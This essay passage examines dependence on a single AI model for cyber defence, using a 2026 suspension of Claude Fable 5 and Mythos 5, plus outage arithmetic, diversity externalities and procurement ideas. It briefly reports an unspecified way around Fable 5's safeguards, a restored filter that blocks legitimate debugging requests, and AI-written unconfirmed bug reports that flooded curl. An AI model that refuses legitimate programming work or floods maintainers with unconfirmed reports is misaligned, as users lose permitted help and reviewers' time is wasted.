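On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models abruptly for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

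The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*, some US organisations regained access after an approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still working to restore it for other partners in the US and abroad.

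Suppose a site faces 1,000 attacks a year, spread evenly, and loses its best model for 19 days. Without a replacement, all of the roughly 52 attacks in that time get past this layer of defense. A backup that misses 15% lets through about eight and stops 44. In the earlier example with *r* = 0.3, running the same weaker model beside the best one all year stopped only 19 more attacks. If such an outage happens more often than about once every two years, the backup stops more attacks as a replacement than it would running permanently beside the best model. It also raises no extra false alarms while it is idle.

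A backup can come from the same company. Anthropic's other models stayed available during the restriction, so a customer could have switched to an older one. But a dispute or technical failure that affects the whole company would make both models unavailable. Buying the same model through several cloud providers doesn't protect against a restriction, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), because the restriction applies to the model whichever provider sells it. For a defender outside the United States, two American suppliers may share the same political risk.

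A restored model may also behave differently. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter that, according to InfoCom, blocks more legitimate programming and debugging requests. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A site that paired Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 could therefore get both answers from Opus 4.8 on those requests.

depthfirst's *Why Defenders Can’t Bet on One Model* argues from these events that security products should not depend on one supplier. depthfirst sells such a product, which sends each task to whichever model does it best. This protects customers from losing access, but it doesn't necessarily diversify their blind spots, since the product may choose the same model for everyone with the same task. A backup also has to be ready. On the platform that Chin's team built, changing suppliers means editing a configuration file, but the site still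 needs to have tested the replacement beforehand.

### Who pays for variety?

A site that chooses an unusual model bears that model's weaknesses, while much of the benefit goes to other sites. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality, and buyers tend to provide too little of it because they consider only their own gains and losses.

Suppose all the hospitals in a region use the model that misses 5% of attacks, and an attack that gets past it reaches every hospital. Assume again that harm grows with the square of the share of hospitals reached. If a quarter of the hospitals switch to the model that misses 15%, and the two models' misses are independent, the region's expected harm falls by about a fifth. But the hospitals that switch miss three times as many attacks as before, so few would volunteer and each would prefer that others switch.

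The argument for making hospitals switch is weaker than it looks. If half of them switch, the expected harm rises by about 8%, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of variety. If only a quarter switch but *r* is 0.3, the harm falls by just 2%. Attackers' preferences may also give hospitals their own reason to choose a less common model. If criminals aim less than a third as many attacks at that model, a hospital using it suffers fewer breaches, even though the model misses three times as large a share of attacks.

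A company that runs several models on other people's code can also add to the maintainers' work unless it confirms and patches the flaws it finds. Chin and colleagues recount that AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed the reviewers of curl, and the project closed its bug bounty programme. Maintainers of FFmpeg, a video-processing project, complained that Google sent them valid reports without fixes.

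A buyer responsible for many sites, such as a health service or a defense ministry, has a stronger incentive to diversify because it bears most of the harm when they fail together. It could keep the best model at most sites and pay for a few to use something different. Agencies could also use procurement rules to ask vendors to name the base model inside each product, so that they don't buy the same one twice. Vendors might object that attackers would learn which model to rehearse against, and that the labels would go out of date for products that switch models constantly. Secrecy may offer little protection, though, since Wang's team identified the base model of some image classifiers with a few queries.

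Regulators could instead limit one supplier's share of a critical sector. Such a limit is easy to check, but two suppliers may license the same model, and a strict limit could push too many sites onto weaker products. Ghanem's measure of joint failure is closer to what a regulator wants to know. A rule based on it would require suppliers to take a common test, which would have to be updated often. Even then, a good result on old attacks would not prove that the products resist an adaptive attacker.

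Public funding can also make diversity cheaper without mandating it. DARPA gave each finalist up to $85,000 for machines and $50,000 for models, and the teams later published their systems. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that Team Atlanta is now working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to make such systems usable on real projects through OSS-CRS. Small projects would then share the cost of connecting several tools, but they would also be exposed to the same platform faults and, by default, would all reach different models through LiteLLM.
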